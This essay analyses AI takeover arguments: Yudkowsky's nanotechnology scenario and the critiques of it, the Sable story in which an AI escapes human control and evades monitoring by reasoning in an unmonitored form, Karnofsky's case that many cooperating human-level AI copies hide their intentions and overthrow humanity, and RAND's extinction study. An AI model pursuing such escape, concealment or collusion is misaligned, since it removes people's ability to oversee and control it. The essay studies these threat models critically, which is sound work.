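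### How long it takes to raise a researcher

*FAQ*, a post by a supporter of reprogenetics, is written for people who think advanced AI will arrive too soon for the field to help. It reports that this objection is very common. Many who raise it expect such AI within a decade or two. AI might speed up the development of reprogenetics, but children would still take years to grow up. The table below assumes that birth comes a year after an embryo is chosen, and that a fast student starts independent research at 25.

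| Method first available | First births | Age in 2040 | First researchers aged 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (embryo ranking, small gain) | 2028 | 12 | 2053 |
| 2032 (strong method, with a great deal of help from AI) | 2033 | 7 | 2058 |
| 2036 (strong method in ten years) | 2037 | 3 | 2062 |
| 2046 (strong method in twenty years) | 2047 | not yet born | 2072 |

Reprogenetics therefore comes too late in Plan A, however well it works. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, and even if enhanced children started research at 18, the oldest in the table would not start until 2046. Plan A could reasonably leave reprogenetics out, although it might still appear as something parents do for their children.

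The answer is much less clear for Plan S because of the length of its halt. If the halt started in 2030 and lasted 25 years, only children from today's weak form of selection would be ready to do research. For the first strongly enhanced researchers to be ready, it would have to last 32 years if the method took ten years to develop, and 42 years if it took twenty. Kman thought that reprogenetics would quite likely work within the next couple of decades and said that a scenario as long as Plan S should mention it.

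But a halt also has to last that long. If, for illustration, the deal has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, its chances of lasting from 2030 to 2062 and to 2072 are about 38% and 28%. At 1% a year those chances are 72% and 66%, and at 5% they are 19% and 12%. An author who expects the deal to collapse early has good reason to give little space to children who would be ready in the 2060s.

The design of the halt can change these odds. One reader suggested that governments should also dismantle the factories and machines that produce advanced chips, and estimated that if the deal then failed, rebuilding them and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. A treaty that lasted only 20 years could then delay AI by 30 to 40 years, long enough for some of the children in the table to grow up. Plan S instead lets chip factories keep expanding slowly under regulation, so the race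 could restart much sooner if the deal collapsed.

The author's own argument about timing concerned a more ambitious scenario, imagined by the reader who asked about Plan S, in which the whole IQ distribution was 3 SD higher. The author had been thinking of a tiny group of very gifted children, and considered a shift of the whole population almost impossible in less than 30 years and very unlikely even in 60. Most people would first have to stop finding the technology abhorrent, which would probably not happen until the first enhanced children had grown up. Their own children, or those of their generation, would then need another 20 years to grow up.

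This is convincing for the whole population, but a much smaller programme could still have a large effect on research, because a shift in the average matters most at the top of the range. About 130 million children are born each year. If IQ followed the usual bell curve across the world, with an average of 100, about 175,000 of them would score above 145 as adults and about 4,100 above 160. Now suppose that some parents use a method that adds 2 SD:

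| Enhanced births per year | Enhanced people above 145 | Enhanced people above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 159,000 | 22,800 |

Ten thousand births a year would add less than 1% to the number of people with IQs above 145, which supports the author's low opinion of a small programme. A million births a year would nearly double that number and multiply the number of people above 160 by more than six. A million is less than 1% of all births, so most parents wouldn't need to accept the technology. These figures are rough, because IQ tests are unreliable at such high scores and many very able people never go into research. Still, they suggest that a programme might be useful if it produced more than a handful of gifted children, even if it fell far short of the entire population. The exchange didn't cover this middle case.

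### Whether smarter people would help

Even if human intelligence enhancement worked and arrived in time, it might not deserve a place in the plan. The author listed other ways a long halt could prepare the world. Developers might have to prove that a system is safe before building it, the public might reason better about AI, and lie detectors or privacy-preserving monitoring might spread.

The reader thought that most of these were obviously weaker than enhancement. The reader suggested that if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, the world might eventually build superintelligence without ever noticing the danger. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations higher, the world would probably have options that people today can't think of. The reader also appealed to the reversal test, a check for status quo bias. Under this test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering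 human intelligence would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

The reversal test is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a smarter world would be worse. It is a weaker objection to the author's worry, which was mostly about the transition. Enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and, being smarter, build it sooner. Or early brain implants might make their users slightly insane, and a million people might use them to build superintelligence in their basements while scientists were still working on a safer version. The transition could be dangerous even if the world would be better off with smarter people once it had adapted to them.

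The reader expected most enhanced people to oppose a race and try to stop the others. The author doubted this because many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, who are racing today, have high IQs. That is weak evidence, because AI companies hire for ability and their staff would have high IQs even if most very intelligent people opposed the race. A better test would compare how often people of high and average IQ support the race, but neither side offered such figures.

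However, a majority against racing might not be enough if a small group could build superintelligence alone. Plan S makes this hard by controlling computing power, but better algorithms would reduce how much a secret project needs. Enhanced researchers would be good at finding such algorithms. A plan that included enhancement would need stricter controls on AI research, or some confidence that the enhanced researchers would follow the rules.

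The benefit of enhancing human intelligence depends largely on how hard alignment is, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One author suggested that safety methods might keep AI under control up to the level of top human experts, and that alignment might then take only a couple of years. In that case, AI researchers could do the necessary work during the 2030s, and enhanced people who reached adulthood in the 2060s would add little.

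The reader thought that alignment could be far harder, and that we might be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Expert-level AI systems might then work on it for ten years and still fail, or produce an answer that no human could check. The reader therefore wanted a long halt to allow time for human intelligence enhancement (HIE): "HIE is what we'd do differently with the extra time". The reader compared building superintelligence now to making an important and irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

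The reader also questioned the goal of building superintelligence within a few decades, arguing that smarter people might find ways to delay it further or might choose to create fast emulations of wise people's brains instead. The advocate of reprogenetics considered brain emulation much riskier than most other ways of raising human intelligence. The reader would have left most such decisions to the smarter people.

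Leaving out human intelligence enhancement affects how readers should compare the two plans. The reader understood the authors to prefer Plan A partly because they didn't see what people would do differently with the extra time in Plan S. If so, the omission removes one of the main arguments for the longer halt. The authors may be right that the argument fails, but someone who reads only the scenario can't weigh it. The omission matters more in a recommendation than in a forecast because readers have to choose between the plans, and a government that chose Plan S could fund the technology.

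### The cost of mentioning it

The author was right to expect a hostile reaction. When *New cause area human intelligence amplification* proposed the topic as a new cause on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person replied that the forum had discussed it more than enough and asked for great care about how debates over eugenics affect the forum's aim of welcoming everyone. A politician would face much harsher criticism, so an author who wants governments to adopt a plan has a legitimate reason to avoid the topic.

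But AI 2040 already contains much that could put such readers off. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that it could persuade policymakers, who don't know or care what an acausal trade is (a bargain between parties who cannot communicate and instead reason about what the other would do). Kman had asked only for a mention of reprogenetics, which would have taken a sentence or two in Plan S and could have included the author's doubts.

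Another reader guessed that Plan A left out enhancement to keep the story approachable. The scenario describes some events from the point of view of an ordinary citizen, who would be harder to relate to if they decided to have their intelligence enhanced in 2035. No author confirmed this guess. The stated reason was a low estimate of what interfaces can do, so new evidence about interfaces could change Plan A. Evidence that reprogenetics works would not be enough to change Plan S, because its author also doubted that smarter people would make the world safer.

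## Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

AI 2027 mentions nanobots only in its charts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, makes molecular nanotechnology central to his best-known takeover story. The story appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

Molecular nanotechnology is only loosely related to what people usually mean by "nanotechnology", according to the forum post *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*. The everyday term covers things like fine coatings and tiny particles.

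### A lower bound on what a superintelligence could do

In the second item on his list, Yudkowsky claims that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good connection to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human industry. In his example, the AI pays or persuades people to do some laboratory work, uses the results to make simple molecular tools, and then uses those tools to build tiny machines that copy themselves from sunlight and air. The machines spread around the world and kill everyone.

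Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a lower bound. He thinks a real superintelligence might do something quite different, but could do at least this well. He chose nanotechnology because researchers had already published detailed calculations of what it could do. AI 2027 relies instead on lobbying and factory building.

His lower bound depends on both the claim that such machines are physically possible and the claim that a superintelligence could build them in time with the tools it could get. The calculations support only the first claim.

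If the example fails, the general claim may still be true, since there may be other routes to overwhelming power. How much confidence a reader should lose depends on what else supported the claim. Suppose one reader gives the nanotechnology route a 60% chance of working, and gives all other routes together a 70% chance if it doesn't. The reader's overall estimate is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, or 88%.

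If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, this estimate falls to 70%. For a second reader who gives the other routes only a 20% chance, the estimate falls from 68% to 20%.

Readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an investigation of the example by a physicist who writes as titotal, debated this using an analogy. Suppose someone warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, answers that the saboteur will blow up the boiler. One reader said that if the boiler turns out to be safe, this is at least some evidence that the ship is safe. That seems right, and it applies to Yudkowsky to the extent that nanotechnology was his usual answer when asked how an AI would take over.

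Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers must get a dangerous AI right on the first attempt. Of his five examples of what makes an AI dangerous, two involve building nanomachines, while others involve manipulating people or creating a smarter successor on hacked computers. He also thinks someone would have to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a deadly one. His usual example is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the act would take. If nanotechnology is impossible, an AI can't use it as a weapon, but developers also can't use it to stop their rivals.

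### What an unbuilt design can prove

The calculations come from exploratory engineering, the method K. Eric Drexler used in *Nanosystems* (1992). He had already described the technology for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In its foreword, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarked that science fiction writers had been the most successful at predicting technology, whereas *Nanosystems* relied on calculation instead of this kind of foresight.

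Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the method in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engineer picks a design that is easy to analyse, even if a better one probably exists, and makes pessimistic assumptions wherever the facts are uncertain. If the design still outperforms existing technology, something at least that good should be physically possible. Drexler, for example, studied computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic computers of the same size.

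Robert Freitas used a similar approach in 1998 to design an artificial red blood cell. He calculated that a microscopic diamond or corundum tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure, but designed the cell to operate at only 1,000. Even with this hundredfold safety margin, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might fail. They use it to show that natural blood cells are far from the best that physics allows.

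Like AI 2027, Yudkowsky and Soares also point to fast-growing living things as evidence, and they add that the ribosomes in every cell build proteins from coded instructions. Evolution has trouble with designs that need several changes at once. If five genes are useful only together and each is found in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. An engineer can make all the changes at once, so they expect engineers eventually to do much better than biology.

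As with the algae in AI 2027, this doesn't show when anyone could build such machines. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA needs only about 50. The supplement compares his cube with a modern memory card and finds that engineers have come within a factor of a thousand, but its own figures suggest a larger gap. The card holds 1/57 as many bits in a storage element 0.6 millimetres across, so if the element is a cube, each bit takes up about 6,000 times as much space as Feynman allowed. After more than sixty years of rapid progress in computing, engineers still haven't reached the density that Feynman correctly said was possible.

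Cautious assumptions can also stop being cautious when reused for another purpose. Drexler assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a machine, which was cautious because it made his designs harder to defend. Freitas later used this assumption to estimate the fastest rate at which self-copying machines could consume living matter. Under that assumption, the machines needed heavy shielding, which slowed their copying, so his supposed maximum was too low. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A forecaster who borrows a number from exploratory engineering therefore has to check in which direction each assumption biases the new conclusion.

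### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known objections came from the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who published them in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley argued that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many tiny "fingers", which would be too fat to fit in the space because they would be made of atoms themselves. He added that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

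Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position and press them together. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and water-based chemistry can't produce steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his proposal relied on mechanical positioning, which doesn't depend on water. The examples from biology were evidence against the claim that precise assembly was impossible in general, but they couldn't show that a dry machine would work with harder materials.

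In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review requested by Congress, a committee of the US National Research Council found that molecules can already assemble themselves into useful materials and simple devices. More complex products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each part goes into place correctly 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-part product comes out perfect 37% of the time, but a 10,000-part product does so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

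Drexler's machines would avoid some of these errors by placing each part deliberately. The committee said they would still need very low error rates, high speeds and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It accepted that his arguments used established science but noted that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

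The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has yet built a space elevator. Both comparisons are fair, and they show that forecasters can't reliably tell from a sound design when a technology will be built.

The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing, welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

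### What happened in the laboratory

In 2023, titotal investigated Yudkowsky's example and first questioned his name for the machines, "diamondoid bacteria". titotal found no scientific papers that used the phrase, and its earliest use online was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. In chemistry, diamondoids are usually small cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but supporters of molecular nanotechnology use the word for many other stiff materials, including sapphire, which contains no carbon.

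A real research programme lay behind the phrase. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build diamond structures by mechanically placing atoms. The collaboration hoped to do this, assemble complex structures and run many assembly tools in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of its listed publications were theoretical.

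One of these papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily but tended to come back up with the tool, much like Smalley's sticky fingers problem. A germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five attempts, and a silicon-tipped tool failed every time. The tools could also fuse together if they touched. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in better simulations, though titotal doubted this.

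Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. He told titotal that his team had spent ten months trying to image a diamond surface and got only a few poor pictures. Without good images, they couldn't tell whether they had placed an atom correctly. They moved to silicon and operated a tiny switch by mechanical force, but the diamond work ended before they had placed any carbon atoms.

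Better simulations would help, but exact quantum calculations are impossible for all but the smallest systems. A commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company said that the usual approximations weren't accurate enough to guide diamond assembly, and that simulations often failed to match experiments. Some more accurate methods take time proportional to the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. The commenter exaggerated in saying that nobody writes programs that use these methods. Chemists use them for small molecules, but they are far too slow for whole machines.

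In titotal's view, the diamond approach would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it ever worked. Moriarty also thought that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. No one had used a scanning probe, a fine needle for moving atoms, to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. DNA looked more promising to titotal because researchers had already folded it into boxes and other shapes and used a DNA device against tumours in mice. More recently, Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, wrote in *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* that general manufacturing at the atomic scale was still at least decades away, although building systems from larger molecules was becoming feasible.

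Past forecasts are also a reason to distrust confident dates. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler had estimated molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and that his own guess was 2010 at the latest.

### Changing the material

Yudkowsky told titotal that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the first term made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble diamond. Covalent bonds are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. As titotal pointed out, ordinary bacteria are full of them, so the new name doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from living things. Yudkowsky presumably meant that strong bonds would replace the weak forces that hold folded proteins in shape.

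The weak forces have advantages, though. A machine that repeatedly picks things up and puts them down needs bonds that break easily. There are also several kinds of strength, as *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* explains, and a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein.

The example arguably never depended on diamond, but Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because of the detailed published calculations, and those mostly assume very stiff materials. Another commenter explained that without this stiffness, parts drift about, each step works only some of the time, and the system needs constant repair, much like a living cell. Such a machine might still be dangerous, but its designer couldn't rely on Drexler's performance figures.

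### Whether superintelligence would be fast enough

The more important reply was that titotal had assumed human researchers when giving the figure of 60 years. One respondent asked whether a million superintelligences could do the work within a few years. This respondent put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, or 95% if any material is allowed. The respondent gave about a 50% chance that superintelligences would actually produce some very powerful nanofactory, and about 5% for a diamond-like one, but admitted that the 50% was little more than a guess.

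They agreed on some points. titotal thought self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria were over 95% likely to be possible, but diamond-like ones no more than 10% likely. They disagreed mainly about how much research was needed and how quickly anyone could do it.

The respondent suggested spreading the probability of success over many possible amounts of research. For example, the first tenfold increase over all human research so far might get a 5% chance of being enough, the next might get 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. A millionfold increase would then have only a 26% chance of success, and reaching 50% would take about fourteen tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase got 15% of the remaining probability instead, reaching 50% would take between four and five. The respondent's guess of 50% therefore depends heavily on how close human researchers already are,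 which nobody knows.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect experiments to cause little delay. They think that superintelligences on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that solving the problem mostly takes thinking. Suppose the 60-year estimate is right for humans and only a tenth of that time is laboratory work. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the other 54 years to about two days, but the laboratory work would still take six years. To finish everything in one year, the AI systems would have to speed up the laboratory work about sixfold. If laboratory work were half of the project, they would have to speed it up about thirtyfold.

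Speeding up laboratory work this much seems possible for AI systems that control a country's laboratories and factories. The respondent imagined a million superintelligences with an obedient nation, and thought that they might build automated laboratories within a year or two. Such a speedup is much harder for an AI that has to work in secret, as in Yudkowsky's example. The commenter with the nanotechnology company believed that someone could eventually build Drexler's machines, but said that this would take years of research that no one could plausibly hide. That commenter is trying to build the technology, so general scepticism about nanotechnology doesn't explain the objection.

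How plausible nanotechnology is in a takeover scenario depends heavily on whether the AI develops it before or after taking over. An AI that already controls a large economy could plausibly develop nanotechnology within years, but by then it may not need nanotechnology to take over. A scenario can reasonably include the technology after the takeover, as AI 2027 does in its charts for 2030. A scenario in which the AI uses nanotechnology to take over requires a much stronger assumption about how quickly and secretly the first machines could be built.

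### The story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares chose different technologies for the story in their book. Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic, escapes human control. According to the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, Sable releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on the AI for cures. Much of the story's biotechnology is beyond what anyone can do today, but Sable doesn't need machines that build things atom by atom.

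Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that they did this deliberately. They think a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming technological advantage, so the book's argument doesn't need nanotechnology. But they write that the most likely outcome is that it invents something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". The story is therefore an example of how a takeover could happen, and it understates the technology they expect a superintelligence to have.

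They also wanted readers to be able to follow events. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course among the plausible ones. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have made itself superintelligent almost at once, but the story would have felt less believable. They used a different standard for the ending, which the book's website describes as their best guess about what is physically possible. The ending is therefore a better guide to their forecast than the slow events before it.

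The change also avoids a credibility problem that had troubled sympathetic readers for years. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post about the use of nanotechnology in arguments for "friendly AI", complained that the way people skipped over the physics set off "every crackpot alarm I have". More recently, the critic Émile Torres cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

Reviewers called the story science fiction even though it left out nanotechnology. The Argument's reviewer called it a "sci-fi parable", and The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, called it a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and found the book's argument poorly developed. These reviewers might have been harsher if Sable had used nanomachines. Still, readers who reject the story now have to dispute its biology, or the AI's abilities and goals, because they can't point to failed experiments with diamond.

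AI in Context went further in removing unfamiliar technology. For its 40-minute video version, it simplified the plot and made Sable more like existing AI systems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book gives Sable some abilities that the most powerful models didn't have but might plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic's monitoring becomes unreliable in the book because Sable starts to think in a form the monitoring wasn't designed to recognise. An AI that reasons in words would be easier to monitor, so replacing that ability removes part of the book's explanation for how Sable escapes notice.

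## Takeover arguments that do without unproven technology

Yudkowsky and Soares kept nanotechnology out of Sable's story but still gave Sable biotechnology that nobody has today. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity without superintelligence or any particular new invention. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

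Karnofsky asks only whether such an attack could succeed. He leaves motive for other essays and asks the reader to suppose that people, for some reason, keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow them.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

He first summarizes the better-known argument, in which a superintelligence outthinks everyone, hacks their computers, manipulates them and designs overwhelming weapons. He says readers who already find this convincing can skip the next part, which is meant to show everyone else that the danger doesn't depend on this scenario. If large numbers of human-level systems are enough for a takeover, a reader who rejects nanotechnology, and even superintelligence, still has to accept the conclusion. The danger would also start earlier, because developers will presumably build human-level systems first.

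The numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI will need. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

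It could equally run about 317 million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, which Karnofsky sets at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At her central estimate, the same computing power would run only about 32 million copies. But he notes that also using her central figures for training would strengthen his case, while putting the first such system further in the future. One reader objected that a developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

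Karnofsky's argument depends on how fast the AI copies multiply and doesn't require them to think faster than people. He thinks their population could quickly reach billions, because they could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The argument depends most on AI systems cooperating with each other. Many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems might keep each other in check, as Buterin hoped in his response to AI 2027. Karnofsky argues that this won't help if the systems side with each other against humans. When a reader asked why systems with different goals would do that, he said there was no clear answer, but he thought it reasonably likely if developers build them all in very similar ways. If half of them sided with humans instead, the large number of systems would help the defenders as much as the attackers.

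The systems also need computers that people can't switch off. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons, so the systems could mostly behave well until they were strong enough to win. If people ration AI instead, most of the world's computing power will be available to an escaped system, which Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder. For readers who doubt that software could threaten anyone, Karnofsky imagines a rapidly growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet, and he thinks we should worry about them.

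The conclusion therefore requires that enough copies exist, that most of them cooperate, that people fail to stop them in time, and that numbers and money can be turned into military power. The AI is still a speculative technology, and Karnofsky includes newly developed weapons among the ways the systems might win, but the argument would still hold if any one of those weapons proved impossible.

### Practical obstacles

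A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Karnofsky's essay, AGI Ruin and an essay by Cotra all skip over practical obstacles. Most of the complaints apply even if the AI uses no exotic technology.

The critic doubts that more researchers would mean much faster science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress, perhaps because good data and instruments are scarcer than researchers. Building things is slow too. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI that relied on human followers would need a human representative, who might turn against it, and governments could freeze its money or blockade its territory.

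A respondent argued that progress in many industries rises predictably with investment, and that many people in history have ruled through someone else. The respondent also thought that an AI might have many powerful technologies to choose from, and would need only one in which intelligence could mostly replace experiments. That may be true, but the argument again relies on the unproven inventions that Karnofsky had set aside.

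The examples of slow construction weaken Karnofsky's main case less than they weaken AGI Ruin, because in his version people build most of the robots and data centres, so the AI systems have to hide only their intentions. The examples matter much more if the systems must build their own weapons in secret, because slower construction leaves more time for discovery. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone discovers the plan and stops it, the plan has an 81% chance of surviving two years of preparation but only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

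Karnofsky gives no timetable, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, and the critic is right to call this a gap. The gap also helps explain why writers are drawn to nanotechnology, because a machine that quickly copied itself from common materials would make the preparation shorter and harder to notice.

### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American policy think tank, reached a more sceptical conclusion in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described its method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then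 tried to disprove this.

Like Karnofsky, they asked whether an AI could succeed and ignored whether it would try. But they counted only human extinction as success, not the collapse of civilisation.

Vermeer's team studied three cases, nuclear war, disease and climate change, which he describes as threats that people commonly see as existential risks. He mentions nanotechnology only when describing the most extreme views about AI. The team therefore asked what AI could do with dangers people already worry about, and left open what a very capable AI might invent.

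Their findings, some of which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes from the report, differed between the threats:

- **Nuclear war:** The world's 12,000 or so warheads could cause a catastrophe but would most likely leave survivors. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them.
- **Disease:** The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population.
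- **Climate change:** Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, but the deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

In every case the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, a way to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while it prepared. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause but that the idea was not absurd. He opposed shutting AI down and recommended safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous gases, and better pandemic monitoring.

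### How the choice of threats affected the finding

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields.

Vermeer writes that his team at RAND doubted AI could wipe out humanity "with any tools hypothetically at its disposal". A study of three tools can't establish this broad version of RAND's claim, because a single working scenario would refute it, however many others failed.

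Leaving out unproven technology strengthens Karnofsky's argument that AI is dangerous, because he gives his imagined attackers less than they might have. The same omission weakens an argument that AI can't kill everyone, since that argument has to account for every tool the attacker might plausibly acquire.

Choosing familiar threats didn't guarantee a reassuring answer, since one of them came close to refuting the hypothesis. The choice probably had more effect on the list of what an AI would need. An AI that depends on human power stations and repair crews would struggle to keep running after the people who run them were gone. The self-copying machines in AGI Ruin would remove that difficulty. RAND did allow for one technology that is still immature. According to the Observatory, RAND's report says the disease scenario would require widespread, generally capable robots. The Observatory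 replies that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work.

RAND's definition of success may have mattered even more than its choice of threats. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The Observatory points out that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million, before the Netherlands surrendered. The example oversimplifies the surrender, because an invading army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for several days, but a country can lose control of its future while nearly all its people are alive.

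The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter called this moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and asked for a concrete strategy RAND had missed. In reply, the Observatory described how rulers have used some of their subjects to kill others, which requires power but no new weapon.

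RAND's findings are compatible with Karnofsky's because defeat, as Karnofsky uses the term, does not require extinction. If a nuclear war left hundreds of millions of people alive under the permanent control of AI systems, Karnofsky would count that outcome as defeat, but RAND would not count it as extinction.

### Whether to mention what sounds like fiction

Karnofsky left out exotic inventions for a logical reason. Others want to leave them out because the inventions put people off, and this has led to a long argument about honesty.

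*For FAI*, written by a doctoral student in computational materials science, gave two reasons against including nanotechnology in takeover stories. A story with AI and nanotechnology is less probable than one with AI alone, and the student thought the nanotechnology was unnecessary because AI could take control by rigging elections, making friends and outplanning its enemies. Its presence also made the student nervous about showing the material to colleagues.

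Some readers agreed, but others answered that nanotechnology was only one of many inventions an AI might use. If so, the argument can succeed without nanotechnology, and the conjunction rule doesn't count against it. Yudkowsky referred the author to Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the physics. The author replied that even if Yudkowsky considered the matter settled, most of his audience didn't, and that writers should start from what readers already accept. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this change of subject. He thought that someone who had called an idea unsupported should withdraw that charge before complaining that the idea was bad publicity.

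Another reader called the preference for manipulation "human-parochial", arguing that people specialize in influencing each other and so assume it's easy, whereas an AI might find it easier to build machines. The author answered that humans control most of the world's resources, so a new AI would have good reason to deal with them. A further reply was that people could shut the AI down if it ignored them.

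Both routes involve abilities that nobody has demonstrated. People have rigged elections, but an AI would have to be far better at it than any human to take over the world that way. Kokotajlo and colleagues had similar doubts about superhuman persuasion when they wrote AI 2027. Replacing nanotechnology with extraordinary manipulation makes a scenario more familiar, but not necessarily better supported.

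The same dispute came up in the comments on AGI Ruin, where one participant argued that people who warn about AI underestimate how much talk of fictional-sounding technology puts others off. The participant suggested using clearly plausible routes to takeover when those are enough for the argument. The reply was that AI matters largely because it would enable further technologies, so people who can't discuss strange inventions can't discuss the problem.

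The respondent also doubted that writers could start with ordinary ideas and introduce the strange ones later. Essays circulate freely, so writers can't control the order in which people read them. Readers who discover that a writer hid an opinion will trust the writer less. Some may notice that the ordinary version of an argument is weaker and leave before hearing the better one. A research field that recruits people with the ordinary version may also struggle to change course later.

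Karnofsky's essay is evidence against part of this reply. His ordinary version is a stronger argument that takeover is possible, because it relies on fewer assumptions. But it is weaker on other points, such as whether a small number of systems could win or whether people would have any warning. A writer who believes that a superintelligence would win within days can't convey that belief by describing a long build-up of human-level systems.

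The risk of misleading readers depends on what the writer tells them. Karnofsky sets out the argument from superintelligence before he puts it aside, so his readers know that he is assuming less than others do. But he doesn't say which route he considers most likely. Yudkowsky and Soares do, but in their online supplement, which many readers of the book won't read.

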